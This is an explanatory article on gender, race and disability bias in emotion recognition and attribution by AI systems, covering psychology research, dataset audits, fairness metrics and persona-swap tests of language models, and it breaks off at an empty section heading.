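# How AI systems attribute different emotions to people by race, gender and disability

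## What these systems do and where a person's identity can enter

Affective computing is the branch of computer science that deals with human emotion. It covers software that estimates how a person feels from a face, a voice or a written message, and machines that display emotion, such as a robot that can smile or frown. Language models now do some of this work without being specifically designed for it. When someone tells a chatbot about a bad day, its reply depends on some estimate of their mood. That estimate can change with the person's identity, even if everything else stays the same. A system may attribute anger to a man and sadness to a woman after the same event, or interpret the same expression differently on a darker face.

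### Three tasks

Suppose a woman has just had a serious argument with a close friend. She is the experiencer, the person who has the emotion. Anyone who judges her feelings from outside, whether a bystander or a machine, is an observer. Three different tasks can arise from this argument, and a system's record on one is weak evidence of its record on the others.

In emotion attribution, the system gets a description of an event and a person, and names the emotion that such a person would be expected to feel. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) gave language models the event "When I had a serious argument with a dear person" and asked for the main emotion. The sentence comes from ISEAR, a survey in which about 3,000 people in 37 countries described times they had felt one of seven emotions. Without a face or voice to assess, the model can base its answer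 only on what it has learned about arguments and about the kind of person described, so the word "man" or "woman" could affect the answer considerably.

Emotion recognition starts from evidence a person gives, such as her expression, her tone or a message she types afterwards. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe its target as "apparent" emotion, the label onlookers would choose, because the true feeling often can't be known. Psychologists dispute how much a face reveals. In practice, recognition overlaps with attribution. The language models in that study are given a caption describing the person and the surroundings instead of the picture itself, so part of any answer has to come from expectation.

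In emotion display, the system chooses an emotion to show. For example, when someone tells a robot about an argument, it might show a sad or worried face. The robot has no feeling inside it that could make this choice correct or incorrect, but people can still ask whether the face suits the situation and whether the robot would have shown the same one to someone else.

### From sensing to behaviour

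In affective adaptation, a system changes its behaviour because of an emotion it has inferred in a user. In a text assistant, the inference is hard to separate from the change in behaviour. For example, a user might write that she has fallen out with her best friend. The model receives her message with the developer's instructions and any notes saved from earlier conversations, then writes a reply that comforts her, advises an apology or suggests that she wait until she has calmed down. Often no emotion label appears, so a tester has to work out from the reply alone which emotion the model inferred.

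The separate stages may be easier to see in a social robot. A camera and a microphone record the person, and one program finds the face while another transcribes the speech. A classifier, or a multimodal model (one that takes images and sometimes sound as well as text), then outputs something like "angry, 70 per cent". A controller uses that output to decide what the robot says, what its face does and how close it comes, so the robot might back away from someone it classifies as angry.

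An identity cue is anything that indicates a person's group to the system, and it can enter either chain at several points. The user may state it, by mentioning that she is Black or uses a wheelchair. Researchers imitate this with a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a member of some group.

The system may also guess a person's identity. Herbert and colleagues use an image model called CLIP to answer the questions who, what, where and how about a photograph. The answer to "who" gives an age and a gender, which can only be man or woman, and the caption then presents this guess to the language model as fact. Such guesses are wrong more often for some groups than for others. FairFace, a program that estimates age, gender and race from a face, classifies race correctly for 93.7 per cent of White faces and 75.4 per cent of other faces on its own benchmark, according to figures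 collected in *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026).

A person's identity can also enter less visibly, through stored memory. If a user mentions a disability in March, it can still be in the notes the assistant reads in June, when she asks about something unrelated.

Dialect and accent pose a different problem because the signal that reveals them also carries the evidence of emotion. Removing the accent from a recording would also change the tone of voice. Disability can cause the same problem. Parkinson's disease, for example, often reduces facial movement, which is what an expression classifier measures.

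### Why stereotype is a likely source

People attribute emotions differently by gender, as AI systems are accused of doing. Herbert and colleagues trace their question to Condry and Condry (1976), who, in *Sex Differences*, had 204 people rate the same infant's reactions to four stimuli. They told half the raters that the infant was a boy and the other half that it was a girl. Ratings differed with the label, and also with the rater's own sex and experience of young children. InThinking's *Condry & Condry (1976)*, a summary for students, adds that the raters were 159 women and 45 men, all at university, and that the nine-month-old was called "David" or "Dana". Reactions to a teddy bear and a loud buzzer were rated much the same under either name. When a jack-in-the-box made the baby cry, which was harder to interpret, the raters saw anger in David and fear in Dana.

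That pairing is the study's best-known result but also its least secure. FORRT's *Sex Differences*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts, lists two later studies. Steuer and colleagues (2010) found that the label made no difference to how participants rated the infant, and Miller (2019) found that explanations of a baby's crying did not follow the pattern of angry boy and frightened girl. Araujo, Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Can gender categorization influence the perception of animated virtual humans?*, used an animated baby and analysed the answers of 79 women and 66 men. The name alone changed the ratings, but in a different pattern. Women saw more emotion in the baby with a girl's name than men did, and men saw more in the one with a boy's name. Men also rated the "boy" as more afraid than the "girl", at 1.85 against 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 10, the reverse of the original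 result. So a label can probably shift what an observer sees in a baby, but the direction of the shift is unsettled.

The evidence from adult faces is clearer. In research that Brescoll (2016) cites, Plant, Hyde, Keltner and Devine (2000) asked people about 19 emotions and found a belief that women feel and express most of them more often than men do, with anger and pride among the exceptions. Participants then judged photographs of faces that mixed anger and sadness. They rated the women as sadder and less angry than the men, and saw some sadness even in women who posed plain anger. When expectant parents watched an ambiguous infant on videotape, only men with strong stereotypes followed this pattern, which is consistent with the mixed results of the baby experiments. Brescoll notes that beliefs about women's greater expressiveness are often two to four times as large as other common beliefs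 about how the sexes differ in personality.

The association also runs from emotion to gender. Neuroscience News' *Women Seen as Happy and Men as Angry Despite Real Emotions* describes three studies in which 256 participants judged faces and voices that varied by degrees from happy to angry and from male to female. Emotion changed the perceived sex more than sex changed the perceived emotion. This suggests that an angry expression could make a system that guesses gender from a photograph more likely to guess "man".

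The usual reference for race is Hugenberg and Bodenhausen's *Facing Prejudice* (2003). They built Black and White versions of animated faces that differed only in skin tone and hair. In the first study, 24 European American students watched the faces change from angry to happy over 16 seconds and pressed a key when the anger had gone. They also took an implicit association test, which infers prejudice from how quickly a person pairs Black or White names with pleasant or unpleasant words. Students who scored higher on prejudice saw anger last longer on the Black faces (a standardised slope of 0.46), but prejudice scores hardly predicted timing for the White faces (0.09). In the second study, another group of 24 watched neutral faces turn hostile, and the more prejudiced students saw anger appear sooner on the Black faces. Self-reported attitudes did not predict the students' responses in either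 study.

This finding is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it concerns differences among White observers and does not show that the average observer sees more anger in Black faces. The samples were also very small. In a related experiment, Kang and Chasteen (2009) tested how long anger seems to last on faces of different ages and races, and the effect of race depended on the age of the face. FORRT's *Beyond the double-jeopardy hypothesis* records that the result held up when Held and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025.

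A model that attributes different emotions to men and women could in principle have learned a real average difference rather than a stereotype. *Gender and Culture Differences in Emotion* (Fischer, Mosquera and colleagues, 2004) starts from a pattern in studies of Western respondents, in which men report more anger and women report more sadness and fear. Even if a model had learned such an average, the average would be poor evidence of what a particular woman felt in a particular argument.

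### How the association reaches a model

A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote. If writers more often describe women as crying and men as enraged, the model's predictions will show the same pattern, even if no developer intended it.

A person's identity can also enter through human labels. The captions of Herbert and colleagues are based on photographs from EMOTIC, a dataset in which annotators picked from 26 emotion categories for each person pictured. These annotators can make the same errors as the students in the experiments above. If they tend to see anger sooner in some faces, their labels will reflect that tendency, and a model trained to match the labels will score better by reproducing it.

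Image collections can also contain links between identity and emotion. Developers train image generators on LAION-5B, a set of billions of pictures with accompanying text gathered from the web. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues sampled about a million of its web addresses, retrieved 464,161 images and found 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. Because the collection has no demographic labels, they used FairFace and DeepFace to estimate age, gender and race. They used another program, Emo-AffectNet, to classify expressions.

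To measure how far a group and an emotion go together they used a statistic called Ducher's Z. Write g for the share of faces in the group, e for the share with the emotion, and b for the share with both. If the two were unrelated, b would equal g × e. When b is larger than that,

Z = (b − g × e) / (min(g, e) − g × e)

so Z is 0 when there is no link and 1 when the overlap is as large as the sizes of the two categories permit. Negative values, down to −1, mean that the combination is rarer than chance.

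The association between men and anger had a Z of 0.42, and that between women and happiness 0.19. If 60 per cent of all faces are male, which is close to FairFace's estimate, a Z of 0.42 means that about 77 per cent of the angry faces are male. Links with age were weaker. People under 30 appeared less often than expected with anger and disgust, and older people less often with fear, sadness and surprise. Links with race were weaker still and varied with the program that assigned the race. The recurring patterns were less fear and surprise among Indian faces, less anger and sadness among Latino faces, and less surprise among Middle Eastern faces. The audit lists no recurring pattern for Black faces, so it does not support the idea that this collection trains models to see Black people as angry.

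The audit looks for bias using an emotion tool that may itself be biased, a circularity the researchers partly acknowledge. The tool, Emo-AffectNet, agrees with the human labels on only 66.4 per cent of its own test images. If it labels men as angry too often, it would find a link between men and anger even in a collection that had none. The audit checks gender labels by comparing FairFace with DeepFace, but it has no check on the emotion labels. A skewed collection also does not translate directly into a skewed model. Earlier work by the same group on expression recognition found that unequal numbers of men and women did little harm, whereas a link between gender and a particular emotion could strongly influence the model's predictions.

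### Measuring a difference

An invented example shows the measures testers use. A helpline installs software that flags angry messages and tests it on 100 men and 100 women. In each group, 20 people say they are angry.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 20 | 20 |
| Flagged as angry | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, and really angry | 18 | 10 |
| Precision | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Recall | 18 of 20 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
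| False-alarm rate | 12 of 80 (15%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |

Precision is the share of people flagged as angry who really are angry. Recall is the share of angry people whom the software flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of people who are not angry whom it flags anyway. In this example, a calm man is six times as likely as a calm woman to be flagged, and the software misses half of the angry women. Overall accuracy would show little of this, since it is 86 per cent for the men and 88 per cent for the women.

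The table cannot show why the groups differ. Perhaps the men wrote more bluntly. A matched-pair test settles this by changing only the identity cue. The helpline could sign each message once as Daniel and once as Anna, then count how often the flag changes. Some models vary from run to run, so the tester should also submit the same version twice to see how often the flag changes without a swap. Herbert and colleagues built their test this way from 1,000 captions. They swapped "man" and "woman", and "he" and "she", and also wrote a gender-neutral version of each caption with words such as "adult" and "this person".

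A matched-pair test is easy to run because it does not require knowing what anyone felt. For the same reason, it cannot show whether a system identifies emotions accurately. Software that flagged every message as angry would pass, because its false-alarm rate would be 100 per cent for both Daniel and Anna.

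## Choosing what counts as a right answer

Testing whether a system names emotions correctly requires a standard to compare its answers with. In the helpline example, the standard was what the writers said about themselves. If the helpline had instead asked three colleagues to judge from each message whether the writer seemed angry, the precision and recall figures would probably have been different.

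No instrument can settle which answer is correct. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on faces and feelings, found no measure of the body or brain that reliably tells one emotion from another. During anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) reports that emotion recognition software scored the Mona Lisa in 2005 as 83 per cent happy, 9 per cent disgusted, 6 per cent fearful and 2 per cent angry. Nobody can check those scores, and even with a living sitter, a tester could only ask her how she felt or ask other people how she looked.

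### Two theories of emotion

Basic emotion theory, which the American psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, holds that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise are part of human biology, and that each has a typical facial expression that people everywhere produce and recognise. For anger, the brows come down, the eyes widen and the lips tighten. The theory allows for some variation from the typical expression, so an angry person might keep their brows still. It attributes larger departures to separate processes, such as suppressing an expression or following a culture's rules about which feelings to show.

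Much of the early evidence came from Papua New Guinea. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026), a review, describes how researchers asked people there to show the face they would make if, for example, their child had died. It reports that Americans recognised these expressions "with high accuracy". Barrett and colleagues give more mixed figures for one such study, in which Ekman showed videotapes of nine people to 34 American students, who chose from six emotion words. The students picked the intended word for 73 per cent of the happy faces, 68 per cent of the sad ones, 51 per cent of the angry ones, 46 per cent of the disgusted ones, 27 per cent of the surprised ones and 18 per cent of the fearful ones. Guessing would give about 17 per cent.

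Constructionists, including their best-known proponent, Lisa Feldman Barrett, think an emotion word names a varied group of events. In their view, instances of anger need not share a facial expression or a bodily pattern, because the brain constructs each one to suit the situation. Someone angry at an obstructive official may do better to smile than to scowl, and to constructionists the smile expresses anger as much as a scowl would. Observers work out what a face means from the situation and from ideas about emotion learned from their culture. Constructionists accept that people have real feelings and that faces carry information, but they deny that any one facial expression is the sign of any one emotion.

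The theories differ on what an emotion label is. *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) explains that basic emotion theory implies that recognition does not depend on who is looking. On this view, the right answer is in the face, and a good enough system could find it. If people instead construct the emotional meaning of a face, a label records what some group of observers agreed on. A system that matches its annotators would then have learned to agree with those particular people, and its score would be weak evidence of whether it can recognize what anyone feels.

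### How often faces match feelings

Barrett and colleagues tested what they call the common view, that an angry person scowls and a scowling person is angry. They note that technology companies were spending heavily on products that assume it. This view is simpler than Ekman's theory, which they did not set out to judge, and even supporters of basic emotions reject such a one-to-one match. The review covers the six emotions above in adults from industrialised countries, people in small remote societies, infants and children, and people blind from birth. It examines the faces people make and the emotions observers infer from them.

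For a facial expression to identify an emotion, people who feel the emotion should usually make the expression (reliability), people who don't feel it should seldom make that expression (specificity), and both should hold across cultures and situations (generalisability). The researchers found problems with all three, and the EU's AI Act lists the same three shortcomings among its reasons for restricting emotion recognition.

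The main evidence on reliability is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 22 per cent of emotional episodes, ranging from 11 to 35 per cent depending on the emotion. The correlation between the intensity of the face and the measured emotion averaged 0.31. Barrett and colleagues class rates between 20 and 39 per cent as weak evidence and require at least 70 per cent for strong evidence. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, an essay for general readers, puts the figure for anger in urban cultures at about 35 per cent, including partial scowls. Software that looked only for scowls would therefore miss about two-thirds of angry episodes.

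Most studies do not report how often a scowl means something other than anger, so this is largely unknown. People certainly scowl when they are confused or concentrating. An invented example shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose a woman is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 35 of those 100. The reliability of her scowl is then 35 per cent, however often she scowls at other times. If she also scowls in 1 per cent of the other 900 moments, that adds 9 scowls, and 35 of her 44 scowls (80 per cent) mean anger. If she is short-sighted and scowls in 20 per cent of the other moments, that adds 180, and only 35 of 215 (16 per cent) mean anger.

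Many tests hide this problem by using posed faces, which resemble the textbook expressions much more closely than spontaneous faces do. Even posed faces vary with the instructions. *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* (2019) reports that participants could copy photographs of all the standard expressions, but when they had only a scenario to act out, the intended emotion stood out clearly only for happiness and surprise. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. A classifier that scores well on textbook poses may do much worse on people who are not posing.

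Culture also changes what observers see. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat to attack in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western textbooks label as fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) found little evidence of universal emotion recognition among the Hadza of Tanzania. In one task, Hadza participants heard a short story and chose between faces. According to Barrett and colleagues, they picked the expected face more often than chance only when it looked more or less pleasant than the alternative. When they could use their own words, they called 65 per cent of the scowling faces angry, but they often used the same word for frowning, nose-wrinkling and gasping faces.

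Some of the disagreement with older studies comes from differences in method. Most experiments give participants a short list of emotion words, so they can't answer "puzzled" or "in pain", and this raises agreement among them. In some of the early fieldwork, when a participant said "she is just looking", the researchers asked for an emotion word instead. People also judge the same scowl differently depending on context, as fearful when they read that the person is in danger, and as determined or puzzled when they read other stories.

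As of 2019, Barrett and colleagues had found no study that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotion in a small, remote society, so they could not say whether people in such societies make the predicted faces in everyday life.

The lowest estimate comes from *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021). Its first analysis included only studies that had checked for the complete predicted expression, muscle by muscle, and found an average co-occurrence of 0.13. Barrett and colleagues' review relied on earlier analyses by the same two researchers, so this result does not independently confirm it. Part of the difference between 0.13 and 0.22 probably reflects the stricter definition, because the earlier work had also counted partial expressions.

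### The case for facial evidence

Critics of that meta-analysis accept its numbers but draw the opposite conclusion. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) points out that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the effects reported by earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. It also argues that the link would have been stronger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had included the studies they left out, such as those of amusement and those that follow the same person from moment to moment.

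Studies that follow one person give higher figures. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* (2024) compared tennis players' feelings after individual points with the emotion they showed. Within the same player, the intensity of the two correlated at 0.58 after won points and 0.64 after lost ones. After a won point, each extra step of felt intensity also roughly doubled the odds that two independent coders would both see a positive expression, so the link did not depend only on how players saw themselves. A system may therefore do better if it has data on how a particular person usually looks. The figures may be lower in an office, because a match is intense and gives players little reason to hide their feelings.

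A weak link can still be useful. If people scowl in 35 per cent of angry moments and 5 per cent of others, a scowl makes the odds of anger seven times higher. Averaged over a cinema audience, such signals might show which scene annoyed people, but they leave a large chance of error when used to judge one job applicant. Barrett and colleagues similarly warn that a result can be better than chance and still too weak for decisions about someone's life. Comparing an effect's size with others in psychology, as the critics do, does not show that it is large enough for such decisions.

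*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study on the defenders' side. It used deep neural networks to look for 16 types of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries, and recorded the settings in which each appeared, such as weddings and sporting competitions. Each expression had its own pattern of settings, and these patterns were 70 per cent the same across 12 world regions. In a press release by Anwar, Keltner says the result supports Darwin's theory that facial expression is universal.

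The study is strong evidence against the idea that facial expressions are arbitrary local customs. However, it links expressions to settings rather than feelings, and a wedding guest may smile out of politeness. The 70 per cent figure describes how similar the regions were, not how often a system would name a person's feeling correctly. Constructionists could also accept the result, since they expect facial expressions to vary with the situation.

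Later work by supporters comes closer to measuring feelings. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished what people experienced. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024) studied how people in six countries interpret expressions, and found that people in all six gave matching labels to the expressions for 12 emotion concepts, including boredom, pain and triumph as well as anger and fear. Both results suggest that faces carry more information than six categories can describe, which is a reason to doubt systems that use only six.

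According to *Faking It Isn't Making It* (2025), researchers generally agree that certain expressions accompany certain emotions more often than chance would predict, but that the relationship is weak and variable. Researchers still disagree about whether these expressions are universal. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (2026) cites growing evidence that they are not. People in East Asian cultures often recognise the standard expressions of fear, surprise, anger and disgust less well than Westerners do, and may associate a broad smile with naivety or incompetence. In November 2026, Northeastern Global News reported Barrett's view that machine learning had not settled how to classify emotions.

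Testers can proceed before theorists settle their disagreement, because both sides accept that a face alone is poor evidence of what an individual feels. A test therefore needs another standard. The three candidates are what the person reports, what observers report, and whether the system's answer stays the same when the person's identity changes.

### Comparing with self-reports

A self-report label is the emotion a person said they felt. It is the natural standard for a system said to detect feelings, because that person has information nobody else has. It can also be used when there is no face to examine. For example, a language model's answers can be compared with the ISEAR survey, whose respondents named their own emotions.

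Self-reports can still be wrong. Barrett and colleagues note that people may have an emotion without noticing it, and that people with a condition called alexithymia struggle to put feelings into words. People also adjust what they show and say depending on who they are with, and they learn to do so early. In an experiment by the psychologist Pamela Cole, preschool children received a beautifully wrapped present that turned out to be something like broken sunglasses. They smiled and thanked the adult who gave it to them, although their slumped shoulders suggested disappointment.

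If one group has more reason than another to hide an emotion, self-reports can make a fair system look biased. Suppose a company tests anger detection software on 100 Black and 100 White call-centre workers, and 30 in each group become angry during a shift. In a survey afterwards, all the angry White workers say they were angry, but half of the angry Black workers write "tired" because a manager has called them aggressive in the past. The software detects exactly the 30 angry workers in each group. Judged by the survey, its precision is 100 per cent for White workers and 50 per cent for Black workers. If the developer retrained the software on the survey answers, it would learn to miss anger in Black workers.

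Private reports, collected soon after the event by someone with no power over the respondent, should reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because a person may have learned over many years not to describe themselves as angry.

### Comparing with observers' labels

An observer label is the emotion that other people said a person seemed to feel. These labels are easy to collect, because annotators can work from stored photographs or messages without contacting anyone in them. They are also the right standard for some purposes, such as testing whether an audience sees the intended emotion in an actor's grimace or a robot's face.

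Observers do not fully agree even on clear, posed expressions. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* (2022) reports that healthy adults choose the expected label about 80 per cent of the time on a widely used set of photographs. Observers' answers also depend on what they have recently seen. In an experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, children and adults sorted faces that ranged from neutral to scowling into "calm" and "upset". Those who saw more scowling faces came to need a stronger scowl to call a face upset. An annotator who has been looking at pictures of protests might therefore label a portrait differently from one who has been looking at holiday photographs.

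Long-term experience also affects how people read faces. Children who have suffered physical abuse see anger in ambiguous faces more readily than other children do. People also tend to be better at recognising the expressions of their own cultural group, so a team of annotators from one country may label faces from other groups less accurately.

Stereotypes cause a more serious problem, because a system can agree equally well with its annotators for every group and still treat the groups differently. In an invented example, the annotators correctly label everyone who is angry, but they also label 15 Black people as angry who are not. A system that copies their labels perfectly repeats those 15 errors.

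| | 100 Black people | 100 White people |
|---|---|---|
| Angry by their own account | 20 | 20 |
| Labelled angry by annotators | 35 | 20 |
| Labelled angry by the system | 35 | 20 |
| Agreement with annotators | 100% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate, judged by own account | 15 of 80 (19%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |

If tested only for accuracy against the annotators' labels, this system would appear perfectly accurate and fair. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would not reveal the error, since the new labels would contain it too. The tester needs evidence that doesn't depend on those annotators' judgments, such as self-reports or a second set of labels from people who saw the same expression on faces of a different race.

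### Checking that the answer stays the same

Under the invariance standard, an attributed emotion should not change when only an irrelevant identity cue changes. Matched-pair tests check this. Herbert and colleagues use a version of the standard in which a model is unbiased if it gives each emotion label equally often to men and to women, because there is no true distribution of emotions by gender to compare it with. They present this as a way to measure models, not as a claim that men and women express emotions equally often.

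Their version compares totals, which makes it looser than the rule itself. Suppose changing "man" to "woman" turns anger into sadness in 100 captions and sadness into anger in another 100. The totals would match, although the model changed its answer 200 times. A tester should also count the pairs in which the answer changed. Even then, if a model gives "anger" for Daniel and "sadness" for Anna, the test cannot show which answer is wrong.

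The standard also depends on what counts as "irrelevant", since identity can be part of what happened. Suppose a stranger on a bus tells a passenger who grew up in the town to go back to their own country. A White passenger might be baffled, while a Black passenger would probably recognise a racial insult and might feel humiliated, angry or afraid. A model that gave the same answer for both would pass the test but miss this difference. Disability can also change what an event means: a broken lift is a nuisance for someone who can take the stairs, but it may force a wheelchair user to miss an appointment.

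One solution is to sort the events before running the test. Losing a wallet or arguing with a friend means much the same to most people, so a change in the answer counts against the model. For events such as the insult or the broken lift, the tester can compare the model's answers with reports from people in each group who have had similar experiences. Some events will be hard to sort. A Black driver may have good reason to fear a traffic stop more than a White driver does, but a model that described every Black driver as terrified would still be stereotyping.

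The way a tester scores emotion can also decide the result. *Robust to Which Measure?* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) describes an analysis of whether more complex stories were also more emotional, using 351,734 written accounts of relationships. The correlation was −0.061 when positive and negative sentences could cancel out, but 0.186 and 0.220 with two measures that kept the emotional strength of each sentence. All three correlations are small, but the sign changed. In a bias test, the same cancelling could hide a model's tendency to rate a message as both more affectionate and angrier when it has a woman's name on it.

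The right standard depends on the task. For emotion attribution, the invariance standard suits ordinary events, and self-reports are better for events where identity plays a part. A system said to recognise feelings should be tested against both standards, with separate results for each group. For emotion display, the test has to rely on invariance and the opinions of observers from several groups.

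### Why ambiguous evidence makes identity matter more

When the evidence is weak, a system that maximizes accuracy will rely more on its prior expectations. If those expectations differ by gender or race, identity will affect the answer most when the face is hardest to interpret.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how this works. Suppose a system must decide whether a person is angry or sad after an argument. Its prior is the probability of anger before it looks at the face, and in this invented case it has learned a prior of 50 per cent for men and 25 per cent for women. The likelihoods state how often angry people and sad people make a particular face. Write p for the prior, a for the share of angry people who make the face, and s for the share of sad people who make it. The probability of anger after seeing the face is

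p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × s)

Suppose half of the men and a quarter of the women are angry, and the rest are sad. Suppose also that 30 per cent of angry people and 20 per cent of sad people press their lips together. The probability that a man with pressed lips is angry is 0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 60 per cent, so the system labels him angry. For a woman with the same expression, the probability is 0.25 × 0.3 / (0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.2), or 33 per cent, so the system labels her sad.

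| Face | Share of angry people who make it | Share of sad people who make it | Probability of anger, man | Probability of anger, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scowl | 60% | 3% | 95% | 87% |
| Pressed lips | 30% | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| Tears | 2% | 40% | 5% | 2% |

The man and the woman get the same label when the face shows a full scowl or tears. The prior still makes the odds of anger three times as high for the man, whatever the face, but clear evidence moves both probabilities so far in one direction that this difference doesn't change the label.

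The errors are uneven even if the priors are accurate. Among people with pressed lips, the system calls every angry woman sad and every sad man angry. Accurate priors would still reduce the total number of mistakes. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 475 would press their lips together, and the system would mislabel 175 of them. A system that ignored gender and used the average prior of 37.5 per cent would call all 475 sad and mislabel 225. So the invariance standard can reduce accuracy when a group difference is real. If the difference is only a stereotype, and men and women are angry equally often, using gender causes more mistakes than ignoring it.

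Training can have a similar effect on a neural network even if the network doesn't carry out this calculation, because identity is most useful for predicting the labels when the other evidence is unclear. Human observers also seem to rely more on identity in such cases, as with the crying baby in Condry and Condry's experiment. Rhue found a racial difference in one commercial system's scores for ambiguous faces.

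A matched-pair test that uses only broad smiles and full scowls could therefore miss most of the effect. Testers should also include faces and messages on which observers disagree, and report those results separately.

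## Testing language models by changing the stated identity

In the simplest matched-pair test of a language model, the tester writes a prompt that describes an event, states the person's identity and asks what emotion the person would feel. The tester sends the prompt once with "man" and once with "woman", and repeats this for each event on a list.

### Giving the model a gender

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues ran this test on the ISEAR survey. They removed entries such as "NO RESPONSE", which left 7,586 events. For each event, they told the model it was a man or a woman and asked, "What is the main emotion you would feel while experiencing this event?" They requested a single emotion and no explanation.

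A model's answers can depend on the exact wording of a persona prompt, so the study used three versions. The mildest told the model who it was and that its answers should reflect that person's knowledge and abilities. Another required answers in "strict accordance" with the identity, and the last said that staying true to the role was critical. The study tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, along with Mistral-7B and GPT-4, in January and February 2024. Combining 7,586 events with three prompts, two genders and five models produced 227,580 answers.

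The models could answer with any word, and they gave 9,641 different responses, including emojis and refusals. The researchers discarded responses longer than one word and merged variants such as "angry" and "anger", which left 212,936 answers.

The models attributed anger to men 13,173 times and to women 7,042 times. They attributed sadness to men 6,886 times and to women 10,635 times. They also attributed pride and frustration more often to men, and joy and fear more often to women. When a model attributed anger to a man, it did the same for a woman in the same situation 53 per cent of the time, and otherwise often chose sadness, fear or hurt. That 53 per cent is about 6,980 answers, nearly all of the 7,042 that attributed anger to women, which suggests that the models hardly ever attributed anger to the woman but not to the man.

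| Model | Anger, man | Anger, woman | Sadness, man | Sadness, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 2,812 | 2,034 | 769 | 972 |
| Llama2-13b | 2,375 | 877 | 684 | 1,562 |
| Llama2-70b | 3,270 | 645 | 1,265 | 2,987 |
| Mistral-7b | 3,109 | 2,608 | 2,618 | 3,425 |
| GPT-4 | 1,607 | 878 | 1,550 | 1,689 |

All five models attributed anger more often to men and sadness more often to women, but the size of the gap varied widely. Llama2-70b attributed anger to men five times as often as to women, while Mistral-7b did so only 1.2 times as often. Within the Llama 2 family, the larger models showed larger gender differences. GPT-4 attributed anger to men nearly twice as often as to women, but sadness at about the same rate to both. However, it used "hurt" 433 times for women and 169 times for men, so a test that measured only sadness would have missed part of the difference. Other emotions were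 less consistent across models. For example, Llama2-7b attributed shame more often to women, and Llama2-70b more often to men.

The researchers also asked the models to explain their answers. Asked about an argument with a loved one, Llama2-7b chose anger when answering as a man, mentioning a "natural instinct" to defend himself, and sadness about the damage to the relationship when answering as a woman. Sometimes only the explanation changed, which counting labels would not reveal. When the event was discovering that one has thought only of oneself, GPT-4 chose surprise for both genders but explained the woman's surprise by the expectation that women be nurturing. However, an explanation is weak evidence of why a model chose a label, because the model can write a plausible reason for almost any answer.

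### Comparing the answers with the survey

A tester can use the survey's self-report labels to find out which of two differing answers is wrong. The woman who reported the argument with a loved one said she had felt angry. Llama2-7b named anger when it answered as a man, but a different emotion when it answered as a woman.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues made this comparison across the survey for one model, Llama2-13b. They changed the prompt so that the model had to pick one of the survey's seven emotions, then calculated precision and recall for each gender.

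| Llama2-13b | Precision | Recall | Recall ÷ precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, man | 0.51 | 0.93 | 1.8 |
| Anger, woman | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| Sadness, man | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| Sadness, woman | 0.46 | 0.98 | 2.1 |

The last column is a further calculation, recall divided by precision, that shows whether the model uses a label too often. Recall is T / N and precision is T / L, where T is the number of times the model uses the label correctly, L is the number of times it uses the label at all, and N is the number of events where the respondent reported that emotion. The result is therefore L / N. A value of 1 means the model uses the label as often as respondents did, though not necessarily for the same events.

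For every 100 events that respondents reported as anger, the model answering as a man labeled about 182 events as anger, 93 correctly and 89 incorrectly. Answering as a woman, it labeled only about 60 events as anger and missed 51 of the 100 angry events. Instead, it attributed sadness to women about twice as often as respondents reported it.

Llama2-13b overused sadness only for women (the ratio for men was about 1), so a general preference for sadness does not explain the difference. Some models do overuse sadness when no gender is stated. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) tested six models with the same seven emotions to choose from, using personas from 15 countries and no stated gender. Several models chose sadness too often, and Mistral identified 95 per cent of the sad events but also labelled many other events as sad.

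The ISEAR comparison has two limits. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues do not say whether they scored each persona on all the events or only on those reported by people of the same gender. The survey also asked respondents to describe an event for each of seven emotions, so anger makes up about a seventh of the events. The comparison can therefore show that the model misjudged these events, but not whether men and women feel anger equally often in daily life.

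### Describing the person from outside

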